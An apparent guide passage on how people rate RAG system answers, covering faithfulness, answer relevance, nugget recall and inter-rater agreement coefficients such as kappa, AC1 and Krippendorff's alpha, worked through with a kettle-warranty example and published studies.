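Answer D, "The documents do not say", is a false claim about the documents, so it should fail. A rater can catch the error only by reading the whole context. Citation-based scoring handles such statements poorly, because even a true one has no passage to cite and would count as unsupported in TREC 2024.

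A related mistake is to treat missing information as a "no". Some of the business records in RAGTruth had empty fields, and models sometimes wrote that a business lacked a feature when the field for it was empty. Niu and colleagues counted this as a baseless claim. Similarly, if the kettle pages don't mention postage, a faithful answer can tell the customer so, but it can't say that the customer must pay for postage.

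P1 and P4 give different lengths for the warranty. If the context contains both, "two years" passes the "according to" test for P1 but contradicts P4, and "three years" does the reverse. Cruz Blandón and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing questions whose answers change over time, including 244 of the 3,662 in English. A company with old pages in its collection can't do that, but it could tell raters to accept an answer only if it reports the conflict, or to prefer the newer page if the dates are visible. Either rule would be better than leaving each rater to choose.

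Common knowledge causes the most subtle disagreements. A rater has to know that a heating element is part of a kettle to understand P1, and nobody would object to relying on that knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give a less clear example, in which a source lists the running times of three films and an answer gives the total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The rater has to add the three numbers and also know that those films make up the trilogy.

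Using outside knowledge to understand a passage is different from using it to add to the passage. Most warranties exclude accidental damage, but an answer that said the kettle's warranty excludes it would be adding a claim. Raters don't always make this distinction. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some of their raters relied on memory to mark sentences as fully supported when the passage contained no evidence for them.

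### Why partial support divides opinion

"Partial support" covers a wide range, from sentences where the passage backs everything but one adjective to sentences where it backs only a single name. A lenient judge will mark sentences near the top of that range as fully supported, and a strict judge will mark those near the bottom as unsupported.

Thakur and colleagues published examples of both from an answer to a question about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. One sentence said Swift became less naive and more discerning about partners as she matured. The cited passage included a remark that she was "way less naive", but the published extract had nothing about being more discerning. The human rater chose no support and GPT-4o chose partial support. Another part of the answer attributed a breakup to an age difference and said Swift's relationships with people nearer her age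 had been less fraught. The published extract covered the age difference but not the comparison. The human rater chose full support and GPT-4o again chose partial support.

In at least three-quarters of the disagreements between the human raters and GPT-4o in that study, one of them had chosen partial support. This is partly because partial support is the middle level of the scale and borders both of the others. The comparison is also between people and a model, so it doesn't show how often two people would disagree.

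Rashkin and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty when they tried a five-point scale. Raters spent longer on answers they rated "somewhat" or "mostly not" attributable. Their ratings agreed slightly more with the experts' when the researchers counted only the top score as a pass, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The half mark can also hide serious errors. "The warranty lasts two years and covers limescale damage" would earn 0.5 for a citation to P1, but a customer who relied on it could end up paying for a repair. Letting raters use the middle label is reasonable because it helps developers find sentences to fix. But when the ratings are used to decide whether an answer is safe to show to customers, partial support should usually count as a fail.

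### How far raters agree about faithfulness

Published agreement figures vary widely. Some are percentages of matching labels and others are agreement coefficients, so the table gives only a rough comparison:

| Ratings | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Whole answer or summary | 91.8% |
| Niu and colleagues | Marked spans | 78.8% |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whole answer in a conversation, yes or no | 88–89%; coefficients of 0.76 and 0.79 |
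| Rashkin and colleagues | Whole news summary, yes or no | 89%; coefficient 0.69 |
| Cruz Blandón and colleagues, larger set | Sentence, supported or not | Coefficients of 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Cruz Blandón and colleagues, larger set | Sentence, with a specific reason | Coefficients of 0.33 to 0.53 |

The RAGTruth figure of 91.8% is well above chance. Raters found unsupported material in 43% of the texts, and two people who each flagged that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. The lower figure for spans shows that two raters can both object to an answer while marking different words. Niu and colleagues sent texts for a third review when the two sets of marks differed considerably.

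In the larger set from Cruz Blandón and colleagues, five raters judged each sentence using a flow chart. They usually agreed on whether the passages supported a sentence, but agreed much less on whether an error was a contradiction, a change of nuance or faulty reasoning. The researchers suspect that some of this subjectivity can't be removed. A count of error types from a single rater is therefore weak evidence about what to fix.

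Cruz Blandón and colleagues also cite much lower agreement in TofuEval, a 2024 dataset of dialogue summaries. Its Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement among a group of raters, was only 0.34 to 0.42 on faithfulness. The task and instructions were different, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause.

Raters can agree closely with each other and still not apply the definition as its designers intended. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their raters with two experts, the agreement coefficients fell to 0.54 on 50 conversational answers and 0.61 on 50 summaries. The experts tended to be stricter. For example, one question was about John Mayer, but the source mostly used only the surname. The raters accepted that it was the same person, but the experts did not.

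The amount of reading probably matters too. Rashkin and colleagues' raters said that reading the source document was the slowest and often the hardest part of the job. The near-perfect agreement that Es and colleagues reported may also have arisen partly because they deliberately created the unfaithful answers.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, give reason to be wary of such artificial errors. They trained a detector that scored 0.996 out of 1 on answers that a model had been told to get wrong, but only about 0.67 on RAGTruth's naturally occurring errors. They tested software, but obvious errors are probably easier for people to detect too.

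Few datasets offer human labels for natural errors in RAG answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues identify five earlier RAG datasets, one of which contains deliberate errors. Their list does not include FaithBench, a 2025 collection of human-labelled summaries by newer models. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on automatic detection, describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG dataset with human-marked spans fine enough to test methods that detect errors word by word. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so its error rates are out of date, but its marked examples can still help train raters.

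TRIVIA+, a new dataset from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, has contexts averaging 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those for RAGTruth's questions. Raters labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and the strictest label determined the verdict on the whole answer. After two rounds of training, individual raters were right about 77% of the time, and labels that two raters agreed on were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore started with two raters per sentence and added up to four more when the raters disagreed.

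## Answer relevance: does the answer address the question?

Es and colleagues call an answer relevant if it "directly addresses the question in an appropriate way". They don't consider whether the answer is true, but they penalise answers that are incomplete or contain redundant information. "The warranty lasts five years and covers the heating element" would therefore score well on answer relevance, even though P1 gives two years.

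### Three requirements in one definition

This definition requires an answer to be about the question, cover all of it, and leave out everything else. "Two years" is about the question and includes nothing extra, but it covers only half of what the customer asked. Answer C covers both halves but adds free postage, which the customer didn't ask about. A rater might give both answers 3 out of 5, although the first needs more text and the second needs less.

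The three-point scale that Rehman and colleagues used has this problem, because raters gave 0.5 to any answer that addressed only part of the question, was noticeably indirect, left out something important or contained a lot of irrelevant material. The two raters gave nearly all of the 90 answers full marks, so they rarely used 0.5. They disagreed on only one answer, but this is weak evidence that the scale works on worse answers.

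The 90% agreement between Es and colleagues' raters was found on deliberately incomplete answers, so it doesn't measure how raters would treat padding. For the automatic score, a language model writes questions that the answer would fit, and software measures how similar they are to the original question. From answer B, a model might write "How long is the kettle's warranty, and when was the company founded?", which omits the heating element and adds the founding date. Changing "two years" to "five years" would produce the same questions, so the score, by design, doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

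Raters for *MTRAG* (2025), a set of test conversations for RAG systems, scored appropriateness and completeness separately. The models did well on appropriateness but worse on completeness.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues define answer relevance more narrowly, as whether the answer is relevant to the question "regardless of the context". They counted a sentence as relevant even if it only added background. In answer B, the sentence about the warranty would count as relevant and the one about 1962 would not, but the rating would not reflect that the answer leaves out the heating element.

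The narrower question is easier to answer consistently. Agreement coefficients were at least 0.93 in all five languages by one measure but as low as 0.63 by another, and both measures were calculated from only ten answers per language. Judging sentences in isolation also produces some odd labels. For example, the sentence "Here are some examples:" in a German answer about universities in Pennsylvania is labelled as unrelated to the question in the published data.

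### Correctness, usefulness and preference

Relevance and correctness ratings don't always change together. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), people rated answers from RAG systems about COVID-19 and substance use. Questions outside the systems' subject lowered average relevance from 4.71 to 4.37 for COVID-19 and from 3.03 to 2.31 for substance use. Correctness fell from 4.43 to 4.38 for COVID-19 and from 4.33 to 4.09 for substance use, but neither change was statistically significant.

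Some teams nevertheless put both qualities on one scale. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, had two colleagues at a telecoms company score 96 answers as follows:

- 5: factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail
- 4: factual, but with too little useful information or too much unimportant information
- 3: partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference answer contains the information
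- 2: factually incorrect
- 1: off-topic

The false five-year answer would get a 2 on this scale, and answer D ("The documents do not say") would get a 3. On answer relevance alone, the five-year answer would score higher. Ranking a refusal above a falsehood makes sense for a company that has to deal with misinformed customers, but the mark no longer shows how well an answer addressed the question.

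Rating scales that mix relevance with correctness can also make an automatic relevance score look worse than it is. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Oro, Granata and colleagues had three experts rate answers from "very poor" (totally incorrect or irrelevant) to "very good" (completely correct and fully relevant). The Ragas answer-relevance score had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.48 with these ratings. A Ragas correctness score, which uses a reference answer, reached 0.67 to 0.79 on questions about books and films, but did worse on Italian financial documents. Oro and colleagues conclude that scores without a reference answer still do not measure quality well. They may be right, but their experts were also rating correctness, which answer relevance is designed not to measure.

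Helpfulness is broader than answer relevance. A customer about to send a kettle back would be glad to hear that postage is free, so C could seem more helpful than A, even though the sentence about postage is padding by the definition above. Perceived usefulness is the rater's impression of that help, and it can be wrong. For example, a rater might find C useful without knowing that the shop charges for postage. An overall preference can also reflect tone, length or layout, and some people might prefer C to A because it leaves out the bad news about limescale.

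### Refusals

Much of the disagreement about how to score refusals comes from treating them all alike. Rehman and colleagues' protocol gives an evasive answer 0 for relevance, which seems right for D because the passages answered the question.

If the retriever had returned only P3, however, "The documents do not say" would have been true and probably the best reply. The Ragas prompt that Rehman and colleagues describe would still give it zero. Suppose 10 questions in a set of 100 have no answer in the documents. A system that answers the other 90 perfectly and declines those 10 would average 0.9 for answer relevance, while one that answers the 90 just as well but invents direct, on-topic answers to the 10 would average 1.

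Several test sets handle unanswerable questions separately. Brabant included 15 questions that the company's documents could not answer and expected the system to say so. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), every score accounts for whether the question is answerable, and a separate measure covers questions that are too vague. On the few unanswerable questions in *MTRAG*'s human evaluation, raters liked Llama 3.1 405B least because it still invented answers.

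Before anyone rates the answers, a team can record whether the context was sufficient for each question. It can then count justified and unjustified refusals, and average answer relevance only over the questions the system tried to answer.

### Near misses, false premises and buried answers

Suppose the system tells the kettle customer, "To claim under the warranty, take the kettle and your receipt to any branch." This is about the warranty, but it answers a different question. Rehman and colleagues' raters would probably give it 0, while raters following Cruz Blandón and colleagues could call it background and therefore relevant. One way to settle such cases is to ask whether the customer would have to repeat the question, as this customer would.

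A question with a false premise causes the opposite problem. If the customer asks why the warranty excludes the heating element, "Because heating elements wear out with use" is direct, complete and short, so it would score well for answer relevance. It would fail on faithfulness, since P1 covers all parts. A better reply is "It covers the element unless limescale damaged it", but a literal-minded rater might mark that down for not giving a reason. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) accepts a refusal or a challenge to the premise, and rejects an answer that treats the false premise as true. Instructions for rating relevance need a similar rule.

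The last case is a 300-word history of the company with one sentence in the middle that fully answers the customer's question. The customer may never find that sentence. On Rehman and colleagues' scale, this response would probably get 0.5, the same as a short answer that covered half the question, but it would get full marks if it were judged only on completeness.

### Checking answers against a list of facts

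Two raters judging completeness may have different ideas of what a complete answer contains. One solution is to list what it should contain before rating any answers. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, trace this method to a TREC question-answering exercise in 2003. Raters listed the facts that belonged in a good answer, called nuggets, and made each one specific enough that they could judge yes or no whether an answer contained it. A "vital" nugget must appear in a good answer, while an "okay" nugget is worth including but not essential.

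Upadhyay and colleagues describe the version used in the TREC 2025 RAG track. With the most human involvement, it works like this:

1. NIST's raters grade passages for relevance, and any passage graded 1 or higher can supply nuggets.
2. Several language models draft nuggets from those passages. GPT-4.1 merges the drafts and removes duplicates, and the software labels each nugget vital or okay.
3. NIST's raters edit the list. They reword nuggets, split complicated ones, change their importance and match each one to a sub-question.
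4. The raters read each answer and decide whether each nugget is fully present, partly present or absent.

The track calls these last three levels full, partial and no support, the same names it uses for citations. Here they describe whether the answer contains a nugget, not whether a passage backs the answer.

The main score is strict vital recall, which is the number of vital nuggets fully present divided by the total number of vital nuggets. Partly present nuggets count for nothing. For the kettle question, the two vital nuggets might be "The warranty lasts two years" (V1) and "It covers the heating element, except for limescale damage" (V2):

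| Answer | V1 | V2 | Strict vital recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Full | 2/2 = 1 |
| B | Full | Absent | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C | Full | Partial | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| D | Absent | Absent | 0/2 = 0 |

B and C tie, even though only C mentions the heating element. If the editor had made the limescale exception a separate okay nugget, C would have scored 1. The wording of the list can therefore affect the score as much as the reading of the answers. Unlike answer relevance as Es and colleagues define it, the score also depends partly on truth, because an answer that gives five years doesn't contain V1.

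A second score counts the sub-questions for which the answer fully includes at least one nugget. In the track's sports example, one answer fully included a nugget about unequal and controversial pay, so the sub-question on athletes' pay counted as covered. The sub-question on cultural influence did not count because the answer only partly included the nugget about the Olympics and the World Cup fostering national pride.

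### How human and automatic scores compare

NIST's raters checked answers from 20 of the TREC 2025 systems to 22 questions against the edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 checked the same answers against the same nuggets, and its scores were higher for all 20 systems. Strict vital recall averaged about 0.34 with GPT-4.1's decisions and 0.25 with the raters'. The system with the highest score from the raters got 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1.

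A year earlier, the difference was reversed. Pradeep and colleagues found that, with edited nuggets, NIST's raters judged 35.6% of nuggets fully present and 6.6% partly present, while GPT-4o judged 27.2% fully present and 18.7% partly present. The model, the questions and the process for drafting nuggets had all changed by 2025, so it isn't clear what reversed the gap. A team that compares one system's human score with another's automatic score could easily pick the wrong system.

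Automatic scoring ranks systems more dependably overall than on individual questions. In the 2024 data, fully automatic scoring ordered the systems much as people did when they checked answers against edited nuggets, with a Kendall's tau of 0.887. On individual questions, tau averaged only 0.490, and Pradeep and colleagues consider the automatic method inadequate for debugging single answers. When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers, the per-question average rose to 0.662. If human time is short, it is probably better spent editing nuggets than checking answers.

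### What the method costs and misses

Writing a list from scratch took NIST's raters about two and a half hours per question in 2024, and editing a draft took about one hour. Checking 45 systems' answers to 56 questions, with about 14 nuggets per question, comes to roughly 35,000 decisions. The other 245 questions got only automatic scores. A list for the kettle question would take minutes, but someone still has to write one for every question, so the method suits a fixed test set better than live traffic.

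Nugget recall doesn't penalise padding or invented content. Of the 20 TREC 2025 systems, the one with the best recall scored only 0.36 for citation precision. The system with the best human ratings for citation support, at 0.84, had the worst strict vital recall, at 0.06. Its sentences mostly matched their sources but left out nearly all the vital information.

In the RAGTIME track, Lawrie and colleagues combine the two concerns. A nugget counts only if the answer states it correctly and backs it with a citation, and the final score is the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support. This mean is low if either part is low. For example, values of 0.84 and 0.06 would give 0.11. The score still wouldn't penalize answer B's sentence about 1962 if that sentence cited P3, because it would be well supported, though irrelevant. The RAG track limits padding more crudely, by capping answers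 at 400 words.

Systems may also be able to predict the list. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that when language models draft the nuggets, a competent RAG system can reproduce or approximate them. A high score may then partly reflect how well the system predicted the nuggets.

Nugget scores also match people's overall preferences only loosely. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) analysed about 5,000 comparisons from Search Arena, where users choose between two answers from models that can search the web. GPT-4.1 wrote the nuggets and checked the answers against them. When users had picked a winner, the nugget scores favoured the same answer in 52% to 55% of cases, and in some of the others the scores were too close to pick a winner. The scores favoured the other answer for 19% of ambiguous questions and 15% of those that mainly needed knowledge.

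One user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered their history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and ways to cook them. The first had the higher nugget score, but the user chose the second. The score depends on a list of vital facts, and for a question like that, nobody can write the list without guessing what the user wanted to know.

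## How rater agreement is measured and what the figures mean

Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers from the kettle shop's system and label each one faithful or unfaithful. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which both gave the same label. If they match on 93 answers, raw agreement is 93%.

An agreement coefficient discounts the matches expected by chance, usually with the following formula:

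- coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a chance-corrected agreement coefficient, the numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Most arguments about these coefficients concern how to estimate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, bases the estimate on how often each rater uses each label. If the first rater calls a share p₁ of the answers faithful and the second a share p₂, then:

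- chance agreement for kappa = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

This is how often the two would match if they used the labels at those rates but on answers picked at random. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, made the case for a different coefficient, AC1. It uses p, the average of the two shares:

- chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

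When the labels split evenly, chance agreement is 0.5 under both formulas. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises towards 1 for kappa and falls towards 0 for AC1.

### Coefficients for other kinds of rating

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and for labels with no order. Other data need other coefficients:

| Coefficient | Kind of rating | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories; a weighted version suits ordered labels | Two |
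| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Any fixed number per answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered labels or numbers | Any number, with gaps allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories | Two or more |
| Gwet's AC2 | Ordered labels or numbers | Two or more |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more |

Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels, so different people can rate different answers. Weighted kappa and AC2 give partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. On the three-point relevance scale that Rehman and colleagues used, a pair of ratings of 0.5 and 1 gets half credit, and a pair of 0 and 1 gets none.

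*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the disagreement between ratings of the same answer, while expected disagreement is the disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool. For numerical scores, the software paper *krippendorffsalpha* uses the squared difference as the measure of disagreement, so a pair of ratings of 5 and 3 counts four times as much as a pair of 5 and 4.

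The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between raters. It treats the steps on a scale as equal, which they may not be. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* also reported Fleiss' kappa because a step from 0 to 1 on the scoring rubric didn't necessarily mean the same as a step from 1 to 2.

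A researcher can calculate the intraclass correlation for one rater's scores or for the average of several raters' scores. The second figure is higher because differences between raters partly cancel out in the average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single rater's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.571, but the intraclass correlation for the panel's average grade was 0.802. By the standard formula, averaging three ratings is enough to produce a rise of that size. A reader who saw only the 0.802 might wrongly conclude that any two of those raters usually gave the same grade.

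Figures from different agreement coefficients are hard to compare. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a test in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data.

### The same raw agreement with very different coefficients

Imagine two sets of 100 answers. In the mostly faithful set, the raters jointly accept 92 answers and jointly reject one. In the mixed set, they jointly accept 46 and reject 47. They split on seven answers in each:

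| | Mostly faithful set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say faithful | 92 | 46 |
| Both say unfaithful | 1 | 47 |
| Only the first rater says faithful | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says faithful | 3 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.914 | 0.500 |
| **Kappa** | **0.19** | **0.86** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| **AC1** | **0.92** | **0.86** |

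In the mostly faithful set, the first rater calls 96 answers faithful and the second calls 95. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19. The average share of answers rated faithful is 0.955, so chance agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.955 × 0.045 = 0.086. AC1 is then (0.93 − 0.086) ÷ (1 − 0.086), or about 0.92.

In the mixed set, one rater calls 50 answers faithful and the other calls 49. Chance agreement is about 0.5 under both formulas, so both coefficients come to 0.43 ÷ 0.5 = 0.86.

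Kappa is so low in the mostly faithful set because random labelling at those rates would already produce about 91% agreement. The raters could exceed that by at most 8.6 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 1.6. In the mixed set, they exceeded chance agreement by 43 points out of a possible 50.

With so little room above chance agreement, a single label can change kappa a great deal. If the first rater had also rejected one of the four answers that only the second rejected, kappa would have been 0.37. If the first rater had accepted the one answer that both rejected, kappa would have been −0.04. AC1 would have stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 in either case.

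Real data show the same pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people labelled 100 texts for each of several published studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45.

### Which coefficient to trust when unfaithful answers are rare

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. Statisticians have argued about this since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to it (Xie, 2013). In an example from Gwet, two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but a statistic closely related to kappa comes out slightly below zero, which Gwet considers plainly wrong.

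According to Gwet, raters guess only when they are unsure, and a guess between two labels has an even chance of producing a match. Nobody can see which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are split. If 95% of the labels are "faithful", the raters can't have guessed often, because guesses would have split the labels more evenly. The estimated share is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of labels that are "faithful", and AC1's chance agreement is half of that share.

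Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2 × p × (1 − p) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rates would *disagree*. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. In their example, two raters each use the common label 90% of the time and never use the rare one on the same case. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

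The mostly faithful set has the same problem. If one rater had rejected four answers at random and the other five, their expected AC1 would have been about 0.91, barely below the 0.92 they got.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested seven reliability measures on a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars, and the researchers combined their judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs. They took agreement on a wrong answer as a sign of guessing, and subtracted twice that amount from raw agreement to get the "true" reliability. In sessions where the labels were split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 averaged 0.62 and kappa averaged 0.04. Across all sessions, raw agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, followed by AC1.

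This is good evidence that kappa can badly understate how often raters agree because they are right. It is less helpful for faithfulness ratings. By the same definition, two people who gave the common label every time in a 99-to-1 session would score 0.98 without ever finding the rare case. People checking a RAG system usually collect ratings to find that rare case.

The dispute is partly about what a coefficient is for. Krippendorff uses it to judge whether ratings can be trusted to represent something worth analysing, and ratings that hardly vary can't distinguish one answer from another. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, defends the simpler view that these coefficients indicate how far raters agree.

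In the mostly faithful set, the two raters rejected eight answers between them, but both rejected only one. Either rater's labels put the overall rate of faithful answers at 95% or 96%, so AC1's high value is reasonable if a developer only wants to know that rate. Kappa gives a better warning if the developer wants a list of answers to fix, because the two raters' lists have only one answer in common. Researchers should publish all four counts so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. When unfaithful answers are very rare, adding more of them to the sample that two people rate also helps.

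Researchers have not settled on one way to report rater agreement. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because relevant documents are scarce in search results. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* gives both kappa (0.411) and AC1 (0.846) for a question that raters answered yes to 11.8% of the time. Those figures imply that when at least one of two raters said yes, both did about a third of the time.

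Many papers also describe coefficients in words, using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary. They designed the bands for kappa, and Vach and Gerke object to applying them to AC1, which usually gives higher values. On this scale, agreement in the mostly faithful set is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

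### Three studies of ratings for retrieval-augmented answers

Es and colleagues report only raw agreement for WikiEval, their set of deliberately worsened answers and passages. Raters agreed on about 95% of pairs for faithfulness and context relevance, and about 90% for answer relevance. With 50 pairs for each quality, the difference is two or three pairs.

Two raters who guessed between two items would agree 50% of the time, so 95% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9 if choices are recorded as "first item" or "second item" and the better item is equally often in each place. If choices are recorded as "original" or "worsened" instead, nearly every choice would be "original", and kappa for the same ratings could be close to zero. Because the flaws were deliberate, the raters' agreement is probably an upper limit on what to expect for two ordinary answers.

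The ragR study by Rehman and colleagues used ordinary output. GPT-4o mini answered 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Neither of the two raters could see the other's labels. The ranges below run across the three documents:

| What the raters labelled | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 or AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
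| Passages, as useful or not | 450 | 95–97% | 0.89–0.93 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Statements in answers, as supported or not | 383 | 95–96% | 0.60–0.75 | 0.95 |
| Statements in reference answers, as supported or not | 130 | 97–98% | 0–0.88 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Whole answers, for relevance | 90 | 97–100% | 0.79 or undefined | 0.98–1 |

The kappa of 0 comes from the *Alice* questions. One rater marked all 30 reference statements as supported, and the other rejected one. Kappa is always 0 when one rater uses a single label and the other uses both. When both raters give every item the same label, as they did for relevance on the other two documents, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

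The two coefficients are close for passages because both labels were common. They are further apart for statements in answers, most of which were supported. The published figures for the policy brief fit only one set of counts, in which one rater marked 15 of the 175 statements as unsupported and the other marked seven of those 15 and no others. The raters agreed on 95% of the statements, but one found more than twice as many unsupported statements as the other. The stricter rater judged 91% of the statements to be supported, and the more lenient rater 96%.

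The study's automatic judge, which also ran on GPT-4o mini, better illustrates how AC1 can mislead. On the same document, it matched the raters on 93% of statements, with an average AC1 of 0.93 but an average kappa of −0.01. Rehman and colleagues describe agreement on faithfulness as "very strong", but acknowledge that the judge and the raters seldom rejected the same statements. A team using this judge to find invented claims would therefore mostly check statements that the raters had accepted.

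The agreement figures for human raters are still encouraging, particularly for passages. But the raters saw only answerable questions, so they never had to judge a refusal. Software had also already split the answers into statements, so the raters didn't have to decide where one claim ended and the next began.

*The Coverage Illusion*, the 2026 study of a working system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia, reported much lower agreement. Three raters independently scored 100 answers from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.50 for answer relevance, 0.60 for retrieval quality and only 0.01 for faithfulness. The paper calls the 0.01 an artefact of the faithfulness scores, which averaged 4.78 and varied little. It argues that even perfectly consistent raters would produce an alpha near zero if nearly every answer got the same score.

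A high average doesn't force alpha down, so that argument is wrong as stated. Suppose each of the three raters had given a 4 to 22 answers and a 5 to the other 78, for an average of 4.78. If all three had given their fours to the same answers, observed disagreement would be zero and alpha would be 1, whereas if each had given them to answers picked at random, alpha would be about 0. An alpha of 0.01 means that the raters gave low scores to the same answers hardly more often than chance would predict.

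The paper is right that the disagreements may have been small. In the random example, any two raters would differ on about a third of the answers, but never by more than a point. Also, when most scores are at the top of the scale, alpha depends on the very few low ones, so it could easily have come out differently with another 100 answers.

The raters' average faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the scores of a language model, Qwen3-32B, which is higher than an alpha of 0.01 would lead one to expect. If the individual ratings were as unreliable as that alpha suggests, the average of three would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.17 with any other scores. One rater may have given most of the low scores, to much the same answers as the model did. Or a few large disagreements may have lowered alpha sharply, since it squares the differences between ratings,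 while barely affecting the rank correlation. A count of how often each rater gave each score would help to show which explanation is right.

So the ratings are decent evidence that these answers were mostly faithful, but the alpha gives no reason to trust any one rater's judgment of which answers were less faithful. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) makes a similar claim about low alphas and supports it better. Alpha for the coherence of written justifications was −0.04, but the two raters' average scores differed by only 0.46 on a 10-point scale, and their individual scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time.

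### "Low agreement, so the ratings are worthless"

A sceptic who sees an alpha of 0.01 or a kappa of 0.19 may want to throw the ratings away. The argument for doing so goes something like this:

1. The agreement coefficient is low, so the raters often gave different labels to the same answer.
2. Each answer has one right label, so whenever two raters differ, at least one of them is wrong.
3. The labels therefore contain many errors.
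4. Any result calculated from labels with many errors is itself unreliable.
5. The ratings are therefore worthless.

A low kappa does not necessarily mean that raters often disagreed. In the mostly faithful set, kappa is 0.19, but the raters differed on only seven answers in 100. Interpreting kappa therefore requires looking at raw agreement as well.

The assumption that each answer has one right label is doubtful for some questions. In *InspectorRAGet*, Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2025) had three crowd workers rate each answer for fluency, answer relevance and faithfulness. The workers rated the dataset's own reference answers highest but also disagreed about them most, especially on relevance. The researchers examined one case with no agreement at all and found that the question and answer were tricky. Raters could also reasonably differ over whether "Two years, including the heating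 element" fully addresses the kettle question, since it doesn't mention limescale.

In a chapter on agreement studies, Artstein argues that a single coefficient can hide differences in how hard the items are and in how individual raters behave. He recommends using disagreements to explore the data, not only to accept or reject a set of labels. This takes some work, because careless rating is easily excused as ambiguity in the question. One way to distinguish the two is to give the same raters some of the same answers a few weeks later. Raters who read the question differently from their colleagues should mostly repeat their own labels, whereas careless raters should often contradict themselves.

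Comparisons between systems can remain reliable even when the labels contain many errors, as Voorhees's rankings of search systems did. In *The Coverage Illusion*, the human raters and the language model ranked five ways of searching the encyclopedia in a consistent order, although the humans rated only 20 answers for each.

This defence holds only if the errors affect both systems equally. Suppose a rater tends to overlook unsupported promises about postage. The comparison is still fair if both systems make such promises equally often, but if only one does, that system will look better than it is, and rating more answers won't correct this.

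Inferring good ratings from high agreement is also risky. For instance, two raters who see only P1 will agree about cover for the heating element and both miss the limescale exclusion. In the bar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, raters facing the hardest task gave the same answer 52% of the time, but more than a third of those shared answers were wrong. Raters in the study by Rashkin and colleagues likewise agreed with each other noticeably more than with experts.

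The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong for an average over many answers, provided the errors don't favour one system. It is much more reasonable when someone will act on individual labels, for example to train an error detector or decide whether a customer sees an answer.

### How many answers to rate

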